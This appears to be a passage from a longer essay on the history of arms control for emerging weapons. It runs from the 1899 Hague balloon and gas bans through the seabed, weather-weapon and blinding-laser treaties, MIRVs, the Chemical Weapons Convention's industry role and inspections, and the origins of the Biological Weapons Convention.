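Crozier argued that it was reasonable to ban dropping explosives from the balloons of 1899. They could not be steered and could carry very little, so their explosives would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But a better balloon might one day strike at the critical point of a battle, settle it quickly and spare everyone elsewhere. For the present, he said, "let us confine our action within the limits of our knowledge"; states could still extend the ban if the improved weapon turned out badly.

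At the 1899 Hague conference, France and Britain supported a five-year ban on launching projectiles and explosives from balloons. Russia sought a ten-year ban but failed, and the conference adopted the five-year ban unanimously. *Declaration (IV,1)* also covers "other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes.

The 1899 Hague ban on projectiles from balloons was set to last five years. *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, on lagen.nu, counts from the day the ban took effect and says it lapsed on 4 September 1905. *The Two Hague Conferences* counts from the signing and puts the end in July 1904. Both dates fall before the second conference met in 1907, and by then the technology had advanced. A German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour. The French prime minister had spent two hours above Paris in the airship *La Patrie*,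 and France planned to station military airships with the forts on its German frontier.

Britain wanted the ban restored, and Hansard (1907) records the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, telling the House of Commons that the government would be glad to support one. Belgium proposed a ban for another five years, and Britain had the term extended to the end of a third peace conference. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Germany, France and Russia voted against it, although Russia had proposed the original ban. Japan abstained because the great military powers were divided, and it saw little use in binding itself towards some of them while it had to keep up with the others.

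Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. The third conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, as lagen.nu notes. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, and German airships were bombing English towns by January 1915.

As Crozier wanted, the time limit led states to reconsider the question once they knew more, but by then some of them also knew where their interests lay. In 1899 no government could tell whom a ban on air attack would hurt. By 1907 France and Germany, two of the states whose agreement mattered most, had working airships and could judge how a ban would affect them. A permanent ban might not have done any better. The gas declaration had no expiry date and most of the same states signed it, yet it also failed in the First World War.

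### Ypres

The ban covered only "projectiles" whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas, and Germany exploited both terms. At Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914, German artillery fired shrapnel shells that also contained an irritant, so spreading the irritant was not their only purpose. The delegates had included the words "sole object" to exempt ordinary explosives, but the words arguably also exempted any gas shell that did something else as well. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres avoided using projectiles by opening several thousand cylinders and letting the wind carry chlorine into the Allied trenches.

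Crozier had warned of this sort of problem in the debate on expanding bullets. The conference defined the forbidden bullet by details of its construction, such as a jacket with cuts in it. Crozier said a technical officer could go on indefinitely designing crueller bullets that fell outside the definition. He wanted to forbid any bullet that did more harm than needed to put a soldier out of action, but the delegates never voted on his amendment.

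Better drafting would probably not have made the gas ban hold. A separate Hague rule of 1899 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons without mentioning projectiles. Britain retaliated for the German attack at Ypres by releasing chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and by 1916 both sides were firing shells whose only purpose was to spread lethal gas, which the gas declaration plainly forbade. The declaration's wording gave Germany an excuse for the first attack, but after that retaliation mattered more. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poisonous gas in war regardless of how it was delivered.

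### The seabed, the weather and lasers

In the 1960s military planners considered putting nuclear missiles on the ocean floor, where an enemy would have trouble finding them. Nobody had done it, and the United States and the Soviet Union already had an obvious alternative in submarines that could carry missiles, evade searchers and return to port for repairs.

In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed banning every military use of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it tracked Soviet submarines with microphones on the ocean floor, and proposed banning only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 largely follows the American proposal. It also forbids installations designed to store, test or launch such weapons, and applies more than 12 miles from the coast.

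Neither government was known to have a lead in seabed missiles that it would lose under the treaty. The United States led in seabed microphones, which the treaty did not restrict. A member that suspects another of a violation may observe its activities on the seabed, provided it does not interfere. It may then ask for consultations and complain to the UN Security Council, but it cannot insist on an inspection. No violation has come to light. The parties may not have needed stronger checks, since building a missile base in the deep ocean would require a lot of visible work by ships.

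Weather weapons looked far more important. In 1954 the US Strategic Air Command declared that the nation that controlled the weather would control the world. *Can they control the weather?* (Canfil, 2024), which draws on hundreds of pages of declassified American documents, notes that Vladimir Putin later said much the same about AI. In Operation Popeye, between 1967 and 1972, the US Air Force seeded clouds over Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply routes. In 1971 Richard Nixon's officials thought that rainmaking techniques were ready or nearly ready, and predicted that the United States would be able to use hurricanes as weapons by the end of the decade. When Popeye became controversial, the White House at first sought ten times as much money for follow-up experiments.

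By late 1972, however, American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union was probably ahead in weather modification. They estimated that the Soviet programme was six times as large as the American one, and that it was behind only on hurricanes, by five to seven years. The United States could either multiply its spending on a science it understood poorly or try to stop both sides. Canfil argues that by 1974 fear of Soviet success had led it to seek a ban, and that public anger over Popeye alone cannot explain the decision. Proposing a ban also gave the Americans a chance to exempt rainmaking and fog control, which they were already good at. The two governments put forward identical drafts in 1975, and the convention opened for signature in 1977.

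This account only partly fits the dates. According to Weather Modification History's *The Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) Weather Warfare Ban*, the United States renounced hostile climate modification in July 1972, even if it should later prove feasible, apparently before the gloomier intelligence estimate. So the government seems to have been willing to give up its most ambitious schemes while it was still fairly confident of its lead. Fear of a Soviet lead better explains why it later sought a treaty than why it renounced those schemes.

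The convention forbids hostile use of environmental techniques that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member. An understanding attached to the text defines "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as months, or about a season. Cabinet (2001) calls these conditions an enormous loophole. Research remains legal. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts or complain to the Security Council, but there are no routine inspections. About 78 countries have joined. US Air Force analysts took up the subject again in the mid-1990s, but Canfil finds that every known weather programme since 1977 has had peaceful aims.

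Laser weapons were much closer to use in battle when states restricted them. By the early 1990s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and several countries were working on models that could damage an enemy's sights or eyes. Eye doctors already knew that a badly burned retina doesn't recover, so states didn't need a war to learn what these weapons would do to people. In 1899, by contrast, Mahan said nobody knew what gas would do in battle.

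Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered experts to study it. The United States, which had some of the most advanced programmes, resisted a ban for years. It changed its policy in September 1995, shortly before states met in Vienna to negotiate, and soon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser. By then Norinco, a Chinese company, was advertising a portable laser for export. The prospect of cheap copies spreading widely may have made the American lead seem less worth keeping. Canfil expects a leading state to accept an early ban in that situation.

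The protocol of October 1995 bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind. It permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily or attack optical equipment, and it does not cover blindness that a lawful laser causes by accident. It has no means of verification, and a government could misrepresent a laser's intended purpose. More than 100 states have joined, and no army is known to have made blinding lasers a standard weapon.

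### Multiple warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar opportunity with multiple warheads and missed it. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The technology let a country add warheads without building more missiles, and it was expected to overwhelm missile defences. But one missile could also destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so each side would have more reason to fire first in a crisis.

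American engineers first tested MIRVs in flight in August 1968, and the strategic arms talks began in November 1969, before either side had deployed them. In spring 1970 each government made an offer that suited its own position. The Americans, who had done much of their testing, proposed to ban flight tests and deployment, with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union had refused before. A test ban would have left the Soviets unable to develop a weapon that the Americans already understood. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, so that they could catch up. American intelligence agencies could watch flight tests from a distance but could not see what a factory was making or how many warheads a missile carried.

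Neither offer led to an agreement. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970. The two countries' 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them soon afterwards. Within a few years Americans were worrying about the safety of their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks from the White House, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

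*The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that different reasons for arms control can depend on different time horizons. That helps explain the American choice, because MIRVs were an advantage to the United States over five years but a danger over fifteen. Uncertainty about the technology had little to do with the failure to ban them, since the Americans knew by 1970 that it worked. If the two governments had discussed a ban in the mid-1960s, before the first flight test, neither would have had a proven weapon to protect. But it might also have been hard to interest them in banning a weapon that was still mostly a design.

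### Did states give up anything they wanted?

Early bans may succeed only when the weapon has little military value. Canfil agrees with much of this, writing that campaigns against military technologies do best when policymakers discover that the technology is ineffective or replaceable. The votes of 1899 are also consistent with this. Within a few weeks, the same delegates refused limits on rifles, field guns and explosives, which their armies knew were useful, and accepted limits on gas shells and balloons, which had not yet proved useful.

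Weather weapons are the most promising counterexample, but they turned out to be poor weapons. Officials told two senators in a secret briefing that Operation Popeye, the U.S. weather warfare program, which cost about $3.6 million a year, had success that was "certainly limited" and impossible to verify, according to Popular Science's *With Operation Popeye, the U.S. government made weather an instrument of war*. RAND's *Recent Hurricanes and Geoengineering* (2024) adds that cloud-seeding research was inconclusive in the 1970s, and scientists then largely turned to forecasting hurricanes.

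But governments act on what they expect, and in 1971 American officials expected a hurricane weapon within the decade. To that extent, the United States did give up something it thought might be valuable. Canfil also suggests that weather control is still primitive partly because of the convention. If so, the ban helped keep the weapon worthless, and it would be circular to explain the ban by the weapon's low value. However, the convention never stopped peaceful research on the same clouds and storms, and nobody has learned to steer a hurricane through that research either. It seems more likely that the superpowers renounced a weapon that they feared but could not have built for a long time.

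The objection is more convincing as a claim that the banned weapons had substitutes than as a claim that they had little value. Blinding lasers worked, but an army that could shoot an enemy soldier or dazzle him gained little from blinding him for life. Seabed missiles would probably have worked too, but submarines did the same job better. By contrast, the small states that defended submarines in 1899 had no other affordable answer to a large navy. On this view, a government considering an early ban should ask what else could do the weapon's job. It may be able to answer that before it knows how well the weapon will perform.

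A weapon's value can also rise after states have banned it. Few armies had much use for gas in 1899, but by 1915 the trench lines had stopped moving and commanders badly needed a way to break through. States did not renew the balloon ban once airships could be steered. The three later agreements have not faced similar pressure. The great powers have not fought a general war since 1971, and no breakthrough has made seabed missiles or weather weapons attractive. Compliance with these agreements is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that limits accepted in advance will hold.

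States went on to restrict both technologies that Canfil studies in detail, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. These cases help show how an early ban comes about, but a government that wants to estimate its chances of securing one also needs cases where states refused limits, such as rifles in 1899 and MIRVs in 1970. None of the agreements described here involved two rivals renouncing in advance a weapon that both were confident would be decisive. The weather convention came closest, but by the time the United States sought it, American officials feared that they were losing.

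## How did the chemical industry go from blocking a treaty to helping write one?

Members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol promised not to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare", but they could still develop, make and stockpile both. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, describes it as a contract in which members made their promise only to one another. A member could therefore answer a gas attack with gas, and it owed nothing to states outside the agreement, to colonies or to insurgents.

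Diplomats had also discussed controlling the supply of gas. In 1920 Britain asked the League of Nations' military advisers about gas. They answered that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, thought nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder than preventing the manufacture of guns. Many war gases also had commercial uses, and Zanders finds that delegates who realised this grew more reluctant to strengthen the laws of war.

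### The Senate in 1926

The United States took the initiative in drafting the Protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. The delay was avoidable. In 1922 the Senate had approved a treaty with the same ban on gas by 72 votes to none, and that treaty failed only because France objected to its rules on submarines. The Senate had voted on that treaty within seven weeks of its signing, but it did not debate the Protocol until December 1926, almost 18 months after the Protocol was signed, and by then the opponents had organised.

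Opponents of the Geneva Protocol included the Chemical Warfare Service, the army branch that had developed American gas weapons during the First World War and now feared abolition. It had allies in the chemical industry and in the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the branch. More than a thousand chemists at the society's 1926 meeting passed resolutions calling the Protocol a danger to the country, and the society lobbied every senator. EBSCO, a reference publisher, also lists the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons as opponents. Meselson's *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* describes another opponent, the National Association for Chemical Defense, as a large lobby formed expressly to prevent ratification. The Protocol's supporters had no comparable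 organisation.

The opponents argued that gas was humane, often saying that it had killed only 3 percent of its casualties, while 25 percent of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died. James Wadsworth, chairman of the Senate's military committee, could not understand why anyone would abolish the least cruel weapon of the last war. Meselson thinks the supporters could have seriously challenged these figures but came unprepared. Their best advocate, General John Pershing, had commanded the American army in France. He warned in a letter that researchers might yet discover a gas that killed instantly and could poison whole populations. The debate ended without a vote, and the Protocol went back to a committee, where it stayed until President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

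According to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written for the intelligence committees, part of the industry was heavily involved in making chemical weapons and lobbied successfully against the Protocol. Soldiers, veterans and academic chemists also made much of the public case against it, and the American diplomat Benjamin Cohen later blamed the isolationism of the time and the fear of any treaty that came from Geneva.

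The chemists changed their minds first. Alan Nixon (1973), then president of the American Chemical Society, reminded the Senate's foreign relations committee that the society had reversed its "long-standing opposition" to the Geneva Protocol. It had done so by September 1970. President Richard Nixon had sent the Protocol back to the Senate that August. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that his secretary of state advised keeping the right to retaliate with gas, and held that the Protocol did not cover herbicides or riot-control agents such as tear gas. American forces were using both in Vietnam. The Senate approved the Protocol in December 1974, and President Ford ratified it on 22 January 1975 (Federation of American Scientists, *Geneva Protocol*).

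### Why the manufacturers changed sides

By then governments were discussing a much more ambitious treaty that would abolish the weapons themselves. It would also put inspectors inside factories, because nearly all the chemicals used to make war gases have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) notes that the United States and Britain in particular would not accept a ban without elaborate checks, partly because armies had used chemical weapons repeatedly and still thought them valuable.

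So the industry had more to fear from the new treaty than it ever had from the Protocol, under which no inspector would have visited anyone. Yet in 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began to support a global ban. The Office of Technology Assessment gives its reasons:

- The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose.
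- They expected to do better by helping to shape the treaty than by waiting for governments to present them with a finished one.
- Supporting a ban would be good for their reputation, and opposing one would be very bad for it. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange during the Vietnam War had taught them how much military work could cost them.

The decisive factor was probably that the manufacturers no longer had a weapons business. A company that still earned money from war gas would also have cared about its reputation and wanted a say in the text, but it might have used that say to weaken the ban. Because the manufacturers had no such sales to protect, they could accept the ban and bargain about inspections. They would also have had little reason to take part if they had not believed the talks would produce a treaty.

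The chemical industry's support for the treaty was less complete than its world body, the International Council of Chemical Associations, later said. The council's paper for a 2008 review conference, *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, claims "full and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations. But the Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that the American industry's support was conditional on careful inspection procedures, and manufacturers in different countries had disagreed about inspections for much of the 1980s.

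### From plant visits to Canberra

Negotiators needed to know how a chemical plant worked before they could write rules for inspecting one. Pugwash, an international movement of scientists, began holding workshops on chemical disarmament in 1974. It took participants to plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States in the late 1970s, and to others during the 1980s (Trapp, 2012, *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). At the workshops, experts and diplomats could informally discuss problems that were not yet ready for negotiation.

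In October 1987, the board of the American manufacturers' association formally adopted a policy of working for the treaty. The association also set up a work group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met government officials regularly to discuss issues the negotiators had not settled.

Governments then held more than 200 trial inspections at government and industrial sites in their own countries. The United States held seven, two of them simulations. In February 1989 a team visited an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made a possible ingredient of nerve agents, and in March 1990 another visited a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore. At a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana that September, a team rehearsed an inspection prompted by suspicion, in which the plant's managers could negotiate over what the inspectors saw. The trials helped negotiators work out procedures and gave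 companies some idea of what a visit would cost and reveal.

In September 1989 Australia hosted the Government-Industry Conference against Chemical Weapons in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the industry representatives spoke for about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work with governments for a global ban. Australia's chief industry delegate said the world's chemical industry had never before made a joint statement on anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the promise followed months of private negotiation, and that the last difficulty was persuading developing countries that a ban would not hold back their economies.

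The pledge mattered because private firms had been selling the ingredients of chemical weapons, often outside government controls. Several European firms were accused of helping Libya. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference. Iran and Iraq took part, having just fought a war in which Iraq used gas on a large scale.

After Canberra, the American, European, Japanese, Canadian, Australian and British associations formed a forum that met regularly in Geneva, where the treaty was being negotiated. The Office of Technology Assessment credits this forum with several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect trade secrets. Will Carpenter, who chaired the executives' work group, said they had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required.

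The forum's boldest proposal would have increased the number of plants open to inspection. Early plans concentrated on plants, mostly in Western countries, that handled known ingredients of chemical weapons. A government that wanted to cheat could use an ordinary plant outside these plans. In June 1991 the associations proposed that inspectors choose at random among all plants capable of making war gases or their ingredients. Inspectors would seldom visit any one plant, competitors elsewhere would share the burden, and cheating would become riskier. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their business secrets.

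Governments adopted only part of this. The United States liked the idea at first, then realised it would open some very sensitive military sites to routine visits, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of the plants covered. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule, to protect young industries. The American objection fits Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control well, in which states refuse inspections that would reveal too much about their forces. American negotiators often cited industry's worries, but the Office found that protecting national security secrets was a much greater problem in the talks.

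None of this shows that industry brought the treaty about. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, attributes the breakthrough mainly to political change in the Soviet Union, which eased the mistrust that had held up the talks. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s and the Gulf War of 1991 added urgency. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992, and governments began signing it in January 1993. The companies' influence is much clearer in the inspection rules than in the decision to ban chemical weapons. Trapp also considers the backing of industry and civil society critical to the treaty's later ratification in many countries.

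### A ban defined by purpose

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The ban still binds them if another member violates it, whereas the Geneva Protocol left room for retaliation with chemical weapons.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers from The Hague, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose and has no complete list of forbidden substances. It counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient used to make one, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. The permitted purposes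 are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

If a chemist invented a new nerve agent tomorrow, it would already be forbidden because it is toxic, unless someone held it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that suited that purpose. A few grams in a laboratory that tests gas masks might be allowed, but a tonne in an army depot would not. The rule also covers familiar substances. A factory may hold 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol to make ink, but an army that stores the same amount to make mustard gas has a chemical weapon even before anyone fills a shell. The 1899 gas declaration could not have covered that stockpile, because it depended on the design of a projectile.

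The clause about types and quantities matters so much in practice because an inspector can measure a quantity but can't see an intention. The list of permitted purposes also leaves room for argument. Police may use riot-control agents, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. Trapp notes that outside groups watch for governments that try to pass off stronger incapacitating drugs as law enforcement.

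### Which plants report, and which receive inspectors

Inspectors cannot look for every toxic chemical, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, that determine who must report and who may be inspected. The lists do not define what is banned. Using chlorine as a weapon violates the treaty, even though chlorine is on none of them.

Schedule 1 contains war gases such as sarin and mustard gas, and ingredients for them that have little or no other use. A country may keep no more than a tonne of these in total, for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk for ordinary purposes, including phosgene, which was used to kill in the First World War. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because their equipment might be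 adapted to make weapons, but excludes oil refineries and explosives makers.

The reporting thresholds below come from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the other figures from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms that expect inspectors.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly amount that a plant must report** | 100 grams | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |
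| **Yearly amount that opens it to inspection** | Any declared production | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| **Minimum notice** | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country | 48 hours before they reach the site | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| **Longest visit** | No limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The Office estimated in 1993 that 200 to 300 American plants would have to report under Schedule 2, about 1,000 under Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 in the last group. But for Schedule 3 and the last group together, a country need not accept more than 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites if that is fewer. A country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 10,000 would receive at most 20, so the average site in the larger country could expect at most one every 500 years. The associations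 had wanted random selection partly to deter cheating, but inspections this rare cannot deter much by themselves in a country with a very large industry.

### One plant, from telephone call to report

A plant that makes 10 tonnes or more of thiodiglycol a year is open to inspection. A British company that made 50 tonnes a year for ink could expect a visit every three or four years, judging by British experience with Schedule 2 sites.

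The government office that deals with the treaty telephones the plant at least two days before the inspectors arrive. Two to four inspectors fly in, or up to six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at the airport, check their passports and written instructions, and compare their sealed equipment with an approved list. The officials then stay with them throughout the visit.

At the plant, a manager briefs the inspectors for up to three hours on what the site makes and where. They arrive knowing little about the plant, because the company's yearly report doesn't describe its manufacturing processes. After the briefing, they may tour the site before agreeing on an inspection plan. Besides the thiodiglycol unit, they usually ask to see control rooms, waste treatment, warehouses, laboratories and the first-aid room. Medical supplies or safety equipment that would make no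 sense in an ink-solvent plant might suggest that it was handling something far more poisonous.

Checking the paperwork takes the most work. The inspectors try to account for all the thiodiglycol over the previous three years, using production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. If the company began a year with 4 tonnes, made 50, sold 47 and lost 1 as waste, it should have 6 tonnes left. If the records show only 3, the inspectors will want to know where the other 3 went.

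Inspectors may also test for chemicals that should not be there, though they do so only occasionally. The plant's own staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. Instruments can detect traces of a war gas, or of what it breaks down into, on a production line, in its waste or even on the factory floor. If the result is unclear, a sample can go to an outside laboratory. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the OPCW's list.

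A company can protect its secrets through managed access, which means restricting what inspectors see while still showing that it complies. It may cover unrelated equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. If the process depends on a secret catalyst, managers could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between. The UK government advises companies to use such measures sparingly because routine use looks suspicious. Companies that use them still have to satisfy the inspectors some other way.

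Within a day of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report, which the company can check for errors and business secrets. Officials make sure the inspectors have wiped their hard drives and take no documents without permission. Small discrepancies are common, and the company usually just corrects its next declaration. The inspectors report a serious one, such as records too poor to account for the thiodiglycol, as an "uncertainty". Other governments hear about it, and under British law the company could face prosecution.

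### Costs and trade secrets

After the first American trial inspection, the company reported spending 100 hours of staff time, worth about $10,000. Industry representatives doubted that a real visit by foreign inspectors would cost so little. The Pentagon estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for large sites with secret military work. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these figures might be too high, since some preparations would be needed only once and staff would learn with practice. Companies would have to pay these costs themselves.

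This was minor for a large company. Environmental rules were already costing the American chemical industry about $4.9 billion a year, and one manufacturer with some 50,000 employees had about 1,700 of them working mostly on regulatory paperwork. The executives who had helped shape the treaty's rules came from large companies, which were best able to comply. Small firms had more to worry about, and many didn't know it. Early in 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty, and only 110 took part.

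Companies feared espionage more than paperwork. Inspectors would come from many countries, including commercial rivals, and could learn things unrelated to weapons. The Office concluded that visits might increase the danger only slightly, because a determined rival had many other ways to steal secrets. It took more seriously the possibility that a company might go to court to keep inspectors out, since the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. American negotiators had secured an allowance for this constitutional limit in the rules on inspections prompted by suspicion, but most routine inspections had no such clause. The Office advised Congress to settle the matter in the law that put the treaty into effect.

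Fifteen years later, the International Council of Chemical Associations reported that the OPCW had caused no major problems with confidential information, but it still had complaints. Modern plants run from central computers whose screens are designed to show everything about a process, so the screens are useful to inspectors and hard to conceal. The council thought sampling raised too many unsolved technical problems to be a priority. More than half of the member states had not yet passed the laws the treaty requires, and national rules on reporting mixtures differed widely, which made extra work for international companies. The council also opposed making routine inspections more searching, because it saw them as a way to build confidence and thought a government that suspected a violation should ask for a special inspection.

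### Ratification and the treaty's record

Hungary became the 65th country to ratify the Convention, which set it to take effect on 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified the next day. This time the main manufacturers' association supported the treaty. By then it also had a commercial reason to do so. Three years after the Convention took effect, members would have to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it, so American companies would have lost their suppliers in member countries if the United States had not joined.

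Members had ten years to destroy their weapons. The largest owners missed that deadline badly, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Members have now destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared, under OPCW inspection. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

Some governments have cheated. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a declared stockpile of 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced six months earlier that it had destroyed its stockpile. Russia denies involvement.

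Novichok agents were not on any schedule at the time. Using them as a weapon was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, without any amendment to the treaty. But because they were unlisted, no plant had a specific duty to report them. Members added them to Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020. A ban defined by purpose can therefore cover a new weapon as soon as it is invented, but the inspection system may take years to include it.

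None of these violations is known to have involved a commercial plant under routine inspection. That could mean the inspections deter companies and governments from misusing such plants, or that a government with its own laboratories doesn't need commercial plants. To deal with secret sites, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it judges the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1993 that the industry expected few of them. According to the UK government, there have been no challenge inspections, although Britain and several other members have held practice ones.

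## Why were biological weapons banned early but left without inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention introduced a ban and an inspection system together. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but in 2026 they are still arguing about how to check compliance. The ban began with one government's decision to give up biological weapons whether or not others did.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

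The United States had been working on biological weapons since 1943. By the late 1960s it had a production plant in Arkansas, stocks of several agents and results from large trials over the Pacific. In spring 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review. He also wanted officials to stop saying "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because the term lumped two separate programmes together, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of declassified American documents. Once officials treated the programmes separately, the president could give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

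Richard Nixon announced the result on 25 November. The United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare and confine itself to defensive research, such as work on immunisation. He justified the decision by saying that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", possibly including global epidemics (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. Officials had reportedly disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological.

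The review had found no compelling military advantage in germ weapons. Soldiers who breathe in anthrax take days to fall ill, so a germ attack could not stop an advance. Wind and sunlight make the dose unpredictable, and a contagious disease could spread back to the attacker's own troops. The United States could also deter a germ attack with its nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the country would use them if anyone used germs on Americans.

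But the Pacific trials had shown that germs could kill on a very large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* therefore suggests a different motive. American planners feared that hostile poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and wanted to mislead them into thinking such weapons weren't worth the effort. The article adds that Nixon was under heavy criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam. These explanations are compatible, because germ weapons added little to the power of a state that already had nuclear weapons but could have added a great deal to the power of one that didn't.

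The drone example helps explain why he did not wait for a treaty. In that example, each side spent 3 to develop a weapon that had a 0.2 chance of being decisive, and the loser of a decisive race lost 50. Suppose the chance is only 0.02. If a government stops while its rival continues, its expected loss is 1, less than the 3 it would spend on competing. If the rival stops, competing brings an expected gain of only 1 for the same spending of 3. Stopping is better in both cases, so the government faces no prisoner's dilemma and has little reason to insist on inspections.

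### A treaty without gas or inspectors

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because the talks on chemical weapons were stuck. Several armies held stocks of gas and expected to need them. The Soviet Union at first wanted a single ban on both kinds of weapon, and argued that a separate treaty would make it easier to keep gas. It changed its position in March 1971, and that August it and the United States put forward identical draft treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those talks took another twenty years.

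An early British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged germ attacks. The final text provides only for consultation among members and for complaints to the Security Council, where any permanent member, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto an inquiry. Nixon had already said that limiting the American programme would not leave the country open to surprise, because its intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes.

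Article I of the Convention forbids members to develop, make or keep "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". It exempts types and quantities justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test of purpose is called the general-purpose criterion, and the chemical treaty used it two decades later. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents in war.

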